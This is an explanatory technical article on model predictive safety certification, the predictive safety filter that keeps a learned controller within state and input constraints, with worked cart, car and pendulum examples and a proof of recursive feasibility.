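# Model predictive safety certification: keeping a learned controller within constraints

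## Learned controllers, constraints and the idea of a safety filter

Model predictive safety certification (MPSC) is a control engineering method that keeps a machine within fixed limits while a controller of unproven safety drives it. The controller is usually learned from data, for example by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) or by imitating a human. At each time step, MPSC uses a mathematical model of the machine to search for a plan that begins with the controller's proposed input and ends in states known to be safe. If such a plan exists, MPSC applies the proposed input. Otherwise, it applies the closest input for which one exists. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) introduced the method, which is also called a "predictive safety filter".

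### State, input and constraints

Control engineers describe a machine by its state, the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, determines how it will move. For a car on a road the state might hold position, heading and speed. The input is whatever the controller can set, here the steering angle and a speed command. With x(k) for the state at time step k and u(k) for the input, the dynamics are a rule that gives the next state:

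x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

The function f can be simple. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulate a small car in 0.1 s steps. At each step, their f moves the car along its heading by its speed times 0.1 s, turns the heading by an amount that depends on speed, steering angle and the 2 m wheelbase, and sets the speed to the commanded value.

State constraints restrict the system to a set X of permitted states, such as those in which the car is on the road. Input constraints restrict the controller to a set U of inputs that the actuators can carry out. In Jun and Joa's model, U contains steering angles below 1 radian and speeds from 0 to 3 m/s. In this literature, safety means that the state x(k) stays in X and the input u(k) stays in U at every time step from now on. This definition does not cover hazards that nobody has written down as a limit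 on the state or the input.

The problem is hard because the constraints must hold at all future times. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a 2023 tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, opens with a car whose steering fails to match the curve of the road for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road at that moment, but it may have reached a state from which it will leave the road whatever the driver does next.

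For example, suppose a car is 0.8 m from the edge of a straight road and drifting toward it at 2 m/s, and its tires can change this sideways speed by at most 4 m/s each second. Steering back at full strength stops the drift within 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m, so the car can still stay on the road. If the controller instead steers outward at full strength for a tenth of a second, the drift grows to 2.4 m/s and the gap shrinks to 0.58 m. The car is still on the road and has broken no limit, but stopping the drift now takes 2.4²/8 = 0.72 m, more than the remaining gap. Even with the best possible steering, the car crosses the edge about a third of a second later.

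A system at rest can also be within its constraints but unable to avoid violating them. Wabersich and colleagues use an inverted pendulum with a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod, a motor limited to 3 newton-metres and a permitted tilt of 0.3 radians. The motor can hold the pendulum against gravity only up to about 0.15 radians. A pendulum standing still at 0.2 radians is within the permitted tilt, but no torque the motor can produce will stop it from falling past 0.3.

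### Invariant sets and safe sets

Checking only that the next state lies in X is therefore not enough. We need an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. In the car example, ignoring the far side of the road, suppose the controller steers back at full strength until the drift is gone, then drives parallel to the edge. Let d be the gap and w the outward drift. The states with w² ≤ 8d, together with all on-road states that have no outward drift, then form an invariant set, and every state in it is on the road. The car started inside this set (4 is less than 6.4), and one tenth of a second of bad steering took it out (5.76 is more than 4.64).

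A related notion, control invariance, does not require a fixed controller. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted input keeps the system in the set. The largest control invariant set within X contains exactly the states from which a violation can still be avoided, so no safety mechanism can protect a system that starts outside it.

A mechanism's safe set is the set of states from which it can guarantee that the constraints hold from then on. Wabersich and Zeilinger define it through a policy that applies a proposed input if that input is certain to keep the next state in the set, and otherwise applies a backup controller. The set is safe if there is a backup controller for which this policy never breaks a constraint. A safe set is at most as large as the largest control invariant set, and in practice it is often smaller. A small safe set makes the mechanism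 intervene in situations that are not dangerous.

### Looking ahead with a model

Control engineering already had a standard technique for handling constraints at future time steps, called model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, a computer uses the model f to predict how the system would move under different input sequences over the next N steps, where N is the horizon. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost among those that respect the constraints. The cost measures what the task is meant to minimize, such as fuel used or distance from a desired path. The computer applies only the first input of that sequence, then measures the new state and solves the problem again with the horizon shifted one step forward, which is why MPC is also called receding-horizon control. Chemical plants and oil refineries have used the technique since the 1980s.

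Plain MPC chooses the input itself, so its task must be written as a cost over predicted states and inputs. Many reinforcement learning tasks do not come in this form. The reward may have no formula and be measurable only after the fact. Wabersich and Zeilinger give this as a reason to leave the task to a learned controller and use predictive control only for the constraints.

### Why learned controllers carry no guarantee

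Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* that most reinforcement learning methods, including the most popular ones, offer no explicit way to handle limits on states and inputs. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the system breaks a limit, but this only discourages violations during training and does not prevent the learned controller from committing them afterward.

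In simulation, Jun and Joa trained four parking policies, one for each parking spot, for 200,000 steps each, with a reward that penalized collisions. They merged the policies into one controller that favors whichever spot looks best from the car's position and heading. They depict two episodes, one with an extra wall across the favored side and one without, and the unfiltered controller ran into an obstacle in both. Two simulated episodes are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a controller trained to avoid collisions can still collide.

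Some learning methods address safety directly, but Wabersich and Zeilinger raise two objections to them. First, these methods often guarantee that a constraint holds only in expectation (on average), so single runs can still violate it. Second, the guarantee typically applies to one policy, so a new task or further training may require a new proof. The complexity of learned controllers also makes it difficult to check a finished policy systematically.

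Learning on a real robot is also risky because a learner improves by trying inputs whose effects it cannot yet predict well, and these can damage the robot long before training ends. A safety guarantee that covers only the finished policy does not prevent this damage.

### What a safety filter promises

A safety filter separates the two jobs. It is a module that receives the current state and a proposed input, passes the input on if it is safe, and otherwise changes it as little as it can. In symbols, with u_L(k) for the input that the learned controller proposes and π_S for the filter, the machine receives

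u(k) = π_S(k, x(k), u_L(k))

In the road example, the controller proposed an outward push of 4 m/s². The largest push that leaves the car inside the safe set after a tenth of a second is about 1.75 m/s², so a filter built on that set would apply 1.75 m/s². If the controller had proposed 1 m/s², the filter would have applied it unchanged. An intervention is a time step at which the filter changes the proposed input.

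"Certification" here applies to one input at one moment, not to approval by an authority. Wabersich and Zeilinger define a proposed input as certified when the filter returns it unchanged and continued use of the filter keeps the system within its constraints at all later times (in their version, with at least a chosen probability). The guarantee therefore covers the system with the filter running, not the learned controller alone, which may remain as unsafe as it was at the start.

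The arrangement works the same way whether the proposal comes from a neural network halfway through training, a controller that a specialist tuned by hand, or a person. Wabersich and Zeilinger compare the filter to electronic stability control in cars, and to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver. For the learner, the machine and filter together behave like a new system without constraints, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it without modification.

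Much of the filter's appeal is that it does not have to be good at the task, since keeping a car on the road is generally easier than driving it well. But a filter can keep a car safe and still prevent it from completing its task. In Jun and Joa's parking tests, a standard filter, which follows only the highest-ranked maneuver, stopped the car near a wall that blocked the favored side of the car park. With a horizon of 20 steps, it reached a parking spot in none of the 50 blocked scenarios. At the same horizon, Jun and Joa's filter, which evaluates all four maneuvers at once, reached a spot in 99 of 100 scenarios, including both blocked and open ones, without a collision.

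The filter also removes the need to analyze the learned controller, but it requires a model of the machine and a measurement of its state. The safety guarantee can be no better than that model and measurement.

### From switching to planning

The arrangement predates its use with machine learning. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described software that lets engineers upgrade a control system while it is running, and demonstrated it on a vapor-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing. An experimental controller runs the system, and a trusted one can take over. Crenshaw (2008), in a doctoral thesis on Simplex, generalized it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

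The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while that controller can still recover. If it waits until the system is about to break a limit, inertia and delay will often make the violation unavoidable, as they did for the car at 0.58 m. Choosing when to switch therefore requires working out the set of recoverable states.

Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin took this step for learning systems in 2011. Their framework computes a safe set from a model and lets a safety controller override the learner at the edge of that set. They obtained the set by reachability analysis, which works backward from the forbidden states to find and exclude every state from which the worst possible disturbance could force the system into them. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) had a real quadrotor learn to control its altitude within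 such a framework, and the learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Akametalu, Fisac and colleagues, 2014), which Zeilinger co-wrote, continued this work. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues) extended it to any learning algorithm.

Reachability analysis can find the largest possible safe set, but it typically computes over a grid that covers the whole state space. For the pendulum, which has two state variables, Wabersich and colleagues used a grid of 101 by 201 points and needed about a minute on a laptop. A full quadrotor model has 12 state variables, so a grid with 100 points for each would have 10²⁴ points.

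Control barrier functions do not need the grid. A barrier function is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter allows only inputs that keep the function from falling too fast. This check takes little enough computation to use on very fast machines. But the designer must first find a suitable function, which Wabersich and colleagues call an open research question, especially when the inputs have limits.

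In 2018 Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed MPSC, which checks safety only for the current state, while the system is running. It searches for a backup plan, a sequence of inputs that takes the system from the next state to a terminal set (a region already known to be safe) without violating the constraints. The terminal set can be small and cautious, because the safe set also includes the states from which a plan can reach it. The safe set does not have to be written down explicitly, since it consists of the states for which the search succeeds. MPSC therefore needs neither a grid nor a barrier function. However, the computer has to solve an optimization problem at every time step.

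### Two names for one family

That paper covered linear systems with bounded disturbances. It called the scheme "model predictive safety certification" but already described the result as a safety filter. In December 2018, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) introduced the name "predictive safety filter" in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, which generalized the method to nonlinear systems with uncertain models. They later revised that paper and put the new name at the start of its title.

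The two names therefore originally distinguished linear from nonlinear systems, but that distinction has not lasted. Wabersich and colleagues list both names and then treat the methods together as predictive safety filters. Work from 2026 mostly uses the newer name. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, for instance, applies the 2026 paper's filter to exploration in deep reinforcement learning, with a set of neural networks as the model. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) lists predictive safety filters next to barrier functions and "model predictive shielding". Shielding is a close relative that switches to a backup policy whenever it cannot show that the system could recover from the learned action.

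Some authors use the name even more broadly. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a "model-free predictive safety filter" that keeps the form of the optimization problem but learns its parameters by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of the system. MPSC in the original sense plans with a dynamics model, and its guarantee depends on that model.

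## How the smallest change to the input is computed

At every time step, an MPSC filter solves one optimization problem, whose unknowns are the inputs for the next N steps. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, give its simplest form, for a model f that predicts the machine exactly. Let x_i be the state predicted i steps ahead, u_i the input planned for that step, u_L the proposed input and X_f the terminal set. The filter then solves

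minimize ‖u_L − u_0‖ over the inputs u_0, u_1, …, u_(N−1)

subject to

x_0 = x(k)

x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) for i = 0, …, N−1

x_i in X and u_i in U for i = 0, …, N−1

x_N in X_f

The condition x_0 = x(k) starts the plan at the state just measured. The chosen inputs and the dynamics then determine every later state. The limits X and U apply along the whole plan, including steps the machine may never carry out. For nonlinear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger add a condition that keeps the plan among states and inputs for which the model is accurate.

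The condition on x_N extends the safety of an N-step plan to all later times. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes how, without this condition, a plan can respect every limit up to the horizon and still end at high speed, close to an obstacle just beyond the horizon. X_f must therefore come with a simple controller that uses only permitted inputs and always keeps the state in X_f. X_f could be a small region around a stable resting point, or any set of states for which engineers already have a safe controller. Because X_f is invariant, a plan also exists at the next step.

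### A cart in front of a limit

Consider a cart on a straight track, with position p in metres and speed v in metres per second. The input u is its acceleration, held constant for one second at a time, so the dynamics are

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u

v⁺ = v + u

where the plus sign marks the value one step later. The motor and brakes can deliver any u between −1 and 1, and the cart must not go past p = 10. The terminal set contains all standstill states with v = 0 and p at most 10. Its controller applies u = 0, which leaves the cart where it is.

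The cart is at p = 6 and moving at v = 2 when the learned controller proposes u = +1. This would take it to p = 8.5, within the limit, but at a speed of 3. If it then braked at full strength, it would pass through 11 and 12.5 and stop at 13.

With a horizon of N = 3, the filter looks for three inputs that bring the cart to a standstill by p = 10. Applying the dynamics three times gives

v_3 = 2 + u_0 + u_1 + u_2

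p_3 = 12 + 2.5u_0 + 1.5u_1 + 0.5u_2

For v_3 to be zero, the three inputs must add up to −2. The last two can contribute at most −1 each, so u_0 cannot be greater than 0. If u_0 is 0, the other two must both be −1. The cart then moves from 6 to 8, 9.5 and exactly 10, while its speed stays at 2 for one step and then drops to 1 and 0. This plan meets every condition. Since 0 is the permitted first input closest to +1, the filter applies u = 0. The size of the change, which the filter minimizes, is 1.

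As in plain MPC, the filter applies only this first input and solves the problem again at the next step. The learned controller proposes a new input each time.

The terminal set matters even in this small example. Without it, a filter with N = 2 would require only that the cart be at or before 10 after each of the two steps. It would allow u_0 = 1/3, because full braking in the second step puts the cart exactly at 10. But the cart would still be moving at 4/3 metres per second, and no permitted input could keep it from being past 10 one second later.

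### The later inputs only have to exist

The only part of the plan that appears in the objective function is u_0. The inputs u_1 to u_(N−1) can take any values that bring the system to the terminal set within the limits.

Suppose the controller in the cart example had proposed −1 instead of +1. After that step the cart is at 7.5 with a speed of 1. It can brake immediately and stop at 8, or coast for a second, then brake and stop at 9. Both plans begin with −1 and have an objective value of zero, so the solver may return either one. The cart receives −1 now in both cases.

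The plan may be something nobody would want to carry out. For a car, it might be to brake as hard as the tires allow. If the learned controller keeps proposing safe inputs, the car never performs this maneuver, because a new plan replaces the old one at every step. The plan shows that a safe course of action remains, and computing it requires no knowledge of the task. Accordingly, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, describe the filter as a model predictive controller whose usual cost function is replaced by the distance between the proposed and the applied input.

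An optimal value of zero means that some plan begins with the proposed input, so the filter certifies the proposal and returns it unchanged. With N = 3, the filter certifies any proposal between −1 and 0 for the cart at p = 6 and v = 2. An optimal value above zero means that no plan of length N starts with the proposal, and the solution contains the replacement. The filter therefore needs no separate test to decide whether to intervene.

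The filter always changes a proposal outside U, even when the machine is in no danger. If the controller proposed an acceleration of 1.5 while the cart was at a standstill far from the limit, a filter with a long enough horizon would return 1.

### What "smallest" means

At the current step, the filter chooses the input closest to the learned controller's proposal, in the chosen norm, from the inputs for which a plan of length N exists.

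The choice of norm matters when there are several inputs, because the inputs can have different units. Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle in only two ways: by turning the wheels 0.3 radians further than proposed, or by driving 1 m/s slower than proposed. With an unweighted norm, the filter compares 0.3 with 1 and changes the steering. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig weight the components of the input with a matrix R in their objective. If R weights the squared steering change 25 times as heavily as the squared speed change, the steering option scores 25 × 0.09 = 2.25 and the speed option scores 1, so the filter slows the car. The designer decides which change counts as smallest by choosing R. Other ways of measuring the distance can change how the filtered machine behaves over time.

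The smallest change now can also lead to larger changes later. Suppose the controller proposes +1 to the cart at every step. With N = 3, the filter applies 0, −1, −1 and 0, so its changes are 1, 2, 2 and 1. Braking steadily at −0.5 for four seconds would also stop the cart at exactly 10, with a change of 1.5 each time. The total is 6 in both cases, but steady braking avoids the two changes of 2. The filter does not choose steady braking because it would change the first input by 1.5 instead of 1.

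In their tutorial, Wabersich and colleagues define an ideal filter that would minimize the total change from the present into the indefinite future. They give several reasons why a computer can rarely solve this problem. The controller's future proposals are usually unknown, especially when the controller is a person or a learner trying random inputs. The total can also be infinite. For example, if the controller keeps proposing +1 after the cart has stopped at 10, the filter has to make a change of 1 at every step forever. Minimizing only the current change avoids both difficulties.

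Because the filter searches only plans of length N, it cannot select a safe input if proving that input safe requires a plan of more than N steps.

### How far ahead the filter has to plan

The table shows the filter's output for the same cart at different horizons, with p = 6, v = 2 and a proposed input of +1.

| Horizon N | First inputs for which a plan exists | Input applied | Plan | Cart stops at |
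|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | – |
| 2 | −1 only | −1 | −1, −1 | 8 |
| 3 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0, −1, −1 | 10 |
| 4 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0, −1, −1, 0 | 10 |

With N = 1, the cart would have to slow from a speed of 2 to 0 in one second, but its brakes can reduce its speed by only 1. The problem has no solution, so this state lies outside the safe set of a filter with a one-step horizon, although the cart can easily stop in time. With N = 2, the cart can reach a standstill only by braking at full strength in both steps. The filter must then change the proposed +1 to −1, which is twice the change that safety requires, and the planned stop is 2 m short of the limit. The filter would also change a proposal of −0.5 to −1, although −0.5 is safe.

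Increasing N beyond 3 gains nothing here, because a filter with N = 3 already finds the largest safe input at this state, which is 0. If the first input is any a greater than 0 and the cart then brakes at full strength, its position after three seconds is 10 + 2.5a, which is past the limit. Gentler braking would take it even further.

At other states, three steps are not enough. Suppose the cart is at p = 0 with speed 2 and a proposal of +1. It could accelerate to speed 3, then brake at full strength and stop at p = 7, so the proposal is harmless. But this plan takes four steps, one to accelerate and three to brake. A filter with N = 4 certifies +1, while a filter with N = 3 reduces it to 0. With N = 2, the filter makes any cart at speed 2 brake at full strength, however much free track is ahead.

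A short horizon therefore causes needless interventions. The filter remains safe, since every plan still ends at a standstill within the limit, but it caps the speed regardless of the distance to the danger. This prevents the learned controller from making full use of the machine. To avoid this, the horizon must be long enough to get from the fastest state the task needs to the terminal set, plus one step for the input being checked.

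The planning horizon for the safety check is often much shorter than the one needed for good driving. Wabersich and colleagues observed in 2019 that a fairly short plan is enough to check whether a car can still brake to a low speed, whereas comfortable, foresighted driving requires planning much further ahead.

A larger terminal set can take the place of a longer horizon. If the cart's terminal set contains every state from which immediate full braking stops the cart by p = 10, a filter with N = 1 returns 0 at p = 6 and v = 2, the same result as the standstill set gives with N = 3. The shorter horizon is enough because the set already accounts for the braking, so the plan doesn't have to include all of it. Such a set is easy to compute for the cart but can be very hard to compute for a machine with many state variables.

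When the horizon is long enough, the filter should change the input only near the edge of the safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated this for a mass on a spring with a damper in their 2018 paper on linear systems. The proposed input was a sum of two sine waves, chosen to produce informative measurements without regard to the limits. Applied directly, it would have broken the state limits within the first few steps. With a horizon of N = 20, the filter kept the mass within the limits and changed the input only when the state was near the edge of the safe set.

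The horizon also mattered in Jun and Joa's parking simulations. In the layout without the extra wall, their standard filter parked the car in all 50 scenarios when it planned 2 s ahead but stalled when it planned only 1 s ahead. The cause may differ from the cart's, because their filters have no terminal set and compare the whole planned path with the learned one instead of comparing only the first input.

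### Quadratic and nonlinear programs

The difficulty of solving the problem depends on the model and the constraints. The easiest common case has a linear model, x⁺ = Ax + Bu with fixed matrices A and B, and polytopic constraints, meaning that a finite list of linear inequalities describes each of the sets X, U and X_f. If the objective is the squared Euclidean distance, the problem is then a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Squaring the distance does not change which input is closest.

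*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* shows the conversion. Since the model is linear, every predicted state is a linear function of the measured state and the planned inputs. The computer can therefore eliminate the states and keep only the inputs, stacked into one vector y. The problem becomes

minimize ½ yᵀPy + qᵀy subject to Hy + b ≥ 0

Only q depends on the proposed input, and only b depends on the measured state. P and H are the same at every step, so the computer can prepare them in advance. The number of unknowns is N times the number of inputs, and the number of inequalities, apart from those for the terminal set, is also proportional to N. For the cart with N = 3, the problem has three unknowns and eleven inequalities: three for the position limit, six for the input limits and two that together force the final speed to zero.

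The objective does not depend on the free later inputs, so it is flat in their directions, which can cause minor numerical difficulties for a solver. The usual remedy is to add a tiny penalty on the later inputs, with weight ε. The filter may then slightly change an input that it would otherwise certify and return unchanged. For example, if the controller proposes −0.5 to the cart at p = 6 and v = 2, a filter with N = 3 and ε = 0.001 returns about −0.50075, because braking slightly harder now reduces the penalty on later braking. An engineer counting interventions has to treat such a difference as zero.

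Quadratic programs of this kind are convex, meaning that any weighted average of two valid plans is also a valid plan. The first inputs of all valid plans therefore form a single connected region without dents, and the filter returns the point in this region nearest to the proposal. There is exactly one such point, and standard solvers find it reliably. Wabersich and colleagues (2019) also point out that convexity makes the applied input a continuous function of the state and the proposal, so a small change in either cannot make the input jump suddenly.

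If the dynamics are nonlinear, or if the permitted region has holes, the filter must solve a nonlinear program, and these properties can fail. In Jun and Joa's parking problem, the car's motion depends on the sine and cosine of its heading, and the car must stay outside rectangular obstacles. One plan may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but their average can run through it.

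Jun and Joa solve their problem with IPOPT, a widely used solver that improves a starting guess until no small adjustment makes it better. The result is a local optimum, so a very different plan, such as one that passes the obstacle on the other side, might need a smaller change to the input. Starting from the previous step's solution helps the solver converge but does not guarantee that it finds the best plan.

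The filter keeps the machine safe as long as its plan is valid, so a valid plan that is only locally optimal protects the machine as well as the best one does. However, it may change the input more than necessary, or change it when no change was needed. A solver can also stop without finding a plan even though one exists, and the filter then has to rely on the unused part of the plan from the previous step.

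## Why the guarantee lasts beyond the planning horizon

The terminal condition protects the machine beyond the N planned steps only if the filter can find a new plan at every step, whatever the learned controller proposes. This relies on recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it also has one at the next step. The proof takes only a few lines when the model is exact and the terminal set is invariant.

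### Shifting the old plan by one step

Suppose that at step k the filter finds the inputs u_0*, …, u_(N−1)*, which lead through the states x_0*, …, x_N*. Let κ be the terminal controller, which keeps the system in X_f. The machine receives u_0* and, because the model is exact, arrives at x_1*. Wabersich and colleagues build a plan for this new state by dropping the first input of the old plan and appending one step of the terminal controller:

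u_1*, u_2*, …, u_(N−1)*, κ(x_N*)

This plan meets every condition of the problem. It starts at the measured state, since the machine is now at x_1*. The inputs u_1* to u_(N−1)* lie in U because the old plan satisfied the input limits, and κ(x_N*) lies in U because the terminal controller uses only permitted inputs. The states x_1* to x_(N−1)* lie in X because the old plan also satisfied the state limits, and x_N* lies in X because the terminal set is part of X. The only new state, the final f(x_N*, κ(x_N*)), lies in X_f because the terminal controller keeps the system there.

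The problem therefore has at least one solution at step k+1 and, by the same argument, at every later step. Since the limits apply to the first state and the first input of every plan, the machine never breaks them.

This argument holds whatever the learned controller proposes. The proposal appears only in the objective, so it affects which plan the filter selects but not whether a plan exists.

In the cart example with N = 3, the filter at p = 6 and v = 2 found the plan 0, −1, −1 and applied the 0. The cart is now at p = 8, still moving at 2 m/s. Dropping the used input and appending 0, which the terminal controller applies at a standstill, gives the shifted plan −1, −1, 0. This plan takes the cart to 9.5, then to 10, and keeps it there. It is also the only valid plan from this state, because the cart needs all of the remaining 2 m to stop. The filter therefore applies −1 whatever the learned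 controller proposes. With more room ahead, the shifted plan would be one of many valid plans, and the filter would usually choose another.

The proof relies on an exact model only to show that the machine arrives at x_1*. If the model is slightly wrong, the machine arrives somewhere nearby, and the shifted plan remains valid only if the filter has planned with margins.

### A feasible start

The proof shows that if a plan exists at one step, another exists at the next, but it does not show that a first plan exists. Wabersich and colleagues therefore limit their safety theorem to systems whose planning problem has a solution at the initial state, and Wabersich and Zeilinger put the same condition on their theorem for nonlinear systems.

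The condition excludes carts that cannot stop before the limit and carts that could but need more than N steps. The usual remedy is to switch the filter on while the machine is inside the terminal set, for example at rest. If the terminal set is invariant, a plan always exists there, because applying the terminal controller for N steps is a valid plan.

The proof also assumes that the limits stay the same. If a new obstacle appears in front of a robot, the old plan may run through it, and then the shifted plan can't be used. The filter has to find a new plan from whatever state the robot is in. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* also points out that a terminal set computed for one environment need not be valid in another.

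### When the terminal set is safe but not invariant

In their 2018 paper on linear systems, Wabersich and Zeilinger also prove safety under a weaker assumption. They require only that the terminal set is safe, meaning that a known controller keeps the system within its limits forever from any state in the set, even if the system leaves the set along the way. A designer therefore doesn't have to show that the system stays in the set.

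A simulated pendulum in the first version of Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear paper illustrates the difference. The pendulum had to swing up from hanging while its angle stayed between −60 and 185 degrees. The terminal set contained all states within 30 degrees of straight down and with a speed of at most 30 degrees per second, and the terminal controller left the motor off. A frictionless pendulum with its mass at the end of a 1 m rod, released at rest from 30 degrees, passes the lowest point at about 93 degrees per second, so it leaves the set. But no swing that begins in the set takes it beyond 32 degrees, which is well within the limits.

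If the terminal set guarantees only that κ keeps the next state in X, the last step of the proof fails. The appended state f(x_N*, κ(x_N*)) may lie outside the terminal set, and the planning problem may then have no solution.

This can happen to the cart if its terminal set contains only the states with v = 1 and p at most 9.5, and its terminal controller brakes at full strength for one second and then applies 0. The set is safe because the cart stops half a metre further on, at p = 10 or earlier, but it is not invariant because the stopped cart no longer has a speed of 1. Suppose the cart is at p = 6 with v = 2, and the learned controller proposes +1. A filter with N = 2 finds the plan 0, −1, which ends at p = 9.5 with v = 1. It applies 0, and the cart moves to p = 8, still with v = 2. The next plan must end two seconds later with v = 1 and p at most 9.5, but the smallest p the cart can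 reach with v = 1 is then 10.5, so the filter has no plan.

The planning problem may have a solution at one step and none at the next, so Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm keeps the last valid plan. When the problem has a solution, the algorithm applies the first input and stores the rest. If the next step has no solution, it applies the second input of the stored plan, then the third, and so on, retrying the full problem at each step. Normal operation resumes once the problem has a solution again. If the algorithm uses all N inputs first, the system is in the terminal set and the terminal controller takes over. If the system starts in the terminal set at a state with no plan, the terminal controller acts from the first step. The safe set therefore consists of all states with a plan, together with the terminal set.

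For the cart at p = 8, the algorithm applies the stored −1, which takes the cart to 9.5. There is still no plan, so the terminal controller brakes again and the cart stops at 10. No two-step plan from this standstill ends at a speed of 1 before 9.5, so the terminal controller keeps applying 0 and the cart stays there for good, even if the learned controller outputs a command to reverse. The fallback is safe, but it can permanently override the learned controller. Adding the standstill states up to p = 10 to the terminal set makes the set invariant, and the cart can then reverse away from the limit.

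In Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear version, if the problem has no solution with horizon N, the algorithm solves it again with horizon N − 1, at the following step with N − 2, and so on until the system reaches the terminal set. Each shorter problem has a solution, because the unused part of the last valid plan solves it. Unlike replaying the stored inputs, this method can still take the learned controller into account, because it finds the input closest to the current proposal that still allows the system to reach the terminal set on time. However, it requires a second optimization within the same time step.

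The filter also relies on the stored plan when the terminal set is invariant but the solver fails to find a new one.

### Building a terminal set

The simplest terminal sets consist of equilibria, states at which some permitted input holds the system still. These sets are invariant by definition and often easy to find. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that they are also small, and that a robot that must be able to reach zero velocity by the end of the horizon has to move slowly. The same requirement capped the cart's speed when its horizon was short.

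Steady motion can serve the same purpose as a standstill. For a simulated car on a straight, narrow road, Wabersich and colleagues chose the states in which the car drives along the middle of the road with straight wheels and no acceleration. An input of zero keeps the car in this set whatever its speed, so a plan can end with the car still moving fast.

Designers can widen a steady state into a whole region by adding a feedback controller. Let e be the deviation from the steady state. Close to it, a linear model e⁺ = Ae + Bu describes the motion well, with u now the deviation of the input from its steady value. The designer picks a matrix K such that the feedback u = Ke drives e back to zero, and then looks for a Lyapunov function, a measure of the deviation that falls at every step. For a linear feedback it can have the form V(e) = eᵀPe, where P satisfies

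(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P ≤ −Q

for a positive definite matrix Q, which means that eᵀQe is positive whenever e is not zero. The inequality makes V fall by at least eᵀQe at each step. The states with V(e) ≤ α form an ellipsoid, called a level set, and the system cannot leave it because V never rises. The designer makes α as large as possible while the ellipsoid stays inside X and the feedback Ke stays within the input limits.

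For the cart, let d be its position relative to a chosen stopping point, and let the feedback be u = −d − 1.5v. The function

V = 2.25d² + 1.25dv + 1.3125v²

then falls by exactly d² + v² at each step. The feedback stays between −1 and 1 wherever V is at most 0.569, which gives an ellipse with speeds up to 0.71 metres per second and positions up to 0.54 m from the stopping point. With the stopping point at p = 9.4, the whole ellipse lies before the limit at 10. A plan no longer has to bring the cart to a complete stop, because ending inside the ellipse is enough.

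In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) built such a set for a car driving close to the limits of its tires. They used a bicycle model, which merges the two wheels on each axle into one, with a nonlinear formula for the tire forces. In their steady states, the car follows the centre line of the track at constant speed. These states depend on how sharply the track bends, so Tearle and colleagues computed 21 of them, from the tightest left turn to the tightest right turn, and linearized the model around each.

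They then looked for a single feedback matrix K and a single ellipsoid shape that work at all 21 steady states. In the Lyapunov inequality, the unknown matrices K and P multiply each other, which makes a direct search non-convex. Substituting E = P⁻¹ and Y = KE turns the condition into a linear matrix inequality, and the search for the largest ellipsoid becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix unknowns. Standard software solves such problems reliably.

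The ellipsoid is invariant for the 21 linear models, but this does not prove that it is invariant for the nonlinear car. To check, Tearle and colleagues ran a second optimization that searches for a state in the ellipsoid and a curvature in the range of bends at which the nonlinear car would leave the ellipsoid in one step. They ran it from 1,000 random starting points and found no such case. If they had found one, they would have shrunk the ellipsoid and tried again. The search could have missed a counterexample, so it does not prove invariance.

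The guarantee also has a gap where the track changes curvature. The steady state jumps there, and the car may end up outside the new ellipsoid. Tearle and colleagues accepted this because the feedback handled the jumps in practice. On their miniature race car, they also let the solver violate the terminal condition and the track limits at a penalty, so that it would always return an answer. The strict proof of recursive feasibility does not cover a filter with these two relaxations.

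For robots with many joints, researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the largest control invariant set. Lunardi and colleagues warn that the guarantee is lost unless the approximation is exactly invariant. Choosing a smaller, more cautious set does not help, because part of an invariant set need not be invariant. For example, the set containing only the state p = 5 and v = 1 lies well inside the cart's largest control invariant set, but the cart leaves it within one step whatever the input.

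Lunardi and colleagues relax the requirement by defining sets that the state may leave for a limited number of steps before it returns. They impose the set at other points of the plan as well as at its end. Their theorems concern plain MPC but address the same question of whether a next plan exists. They prove recursive feasibility for some of these sets, and safety through an abort procedure for others. In simulations of a six-joint robot arm, their controllers violated constraints less often than existing methods. They suspect that the wider classes of sets are easier to compute and certify, but have not tested this thoroughly. They also correct an error in their earlier theory about which property the set must have.

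### A safe set that nobody stores

The terminal set is the only set the designer has to compute. The filter's full safe set remains implicit, and the filter checks whether a state belongs to it by solving the planning problem for that state.

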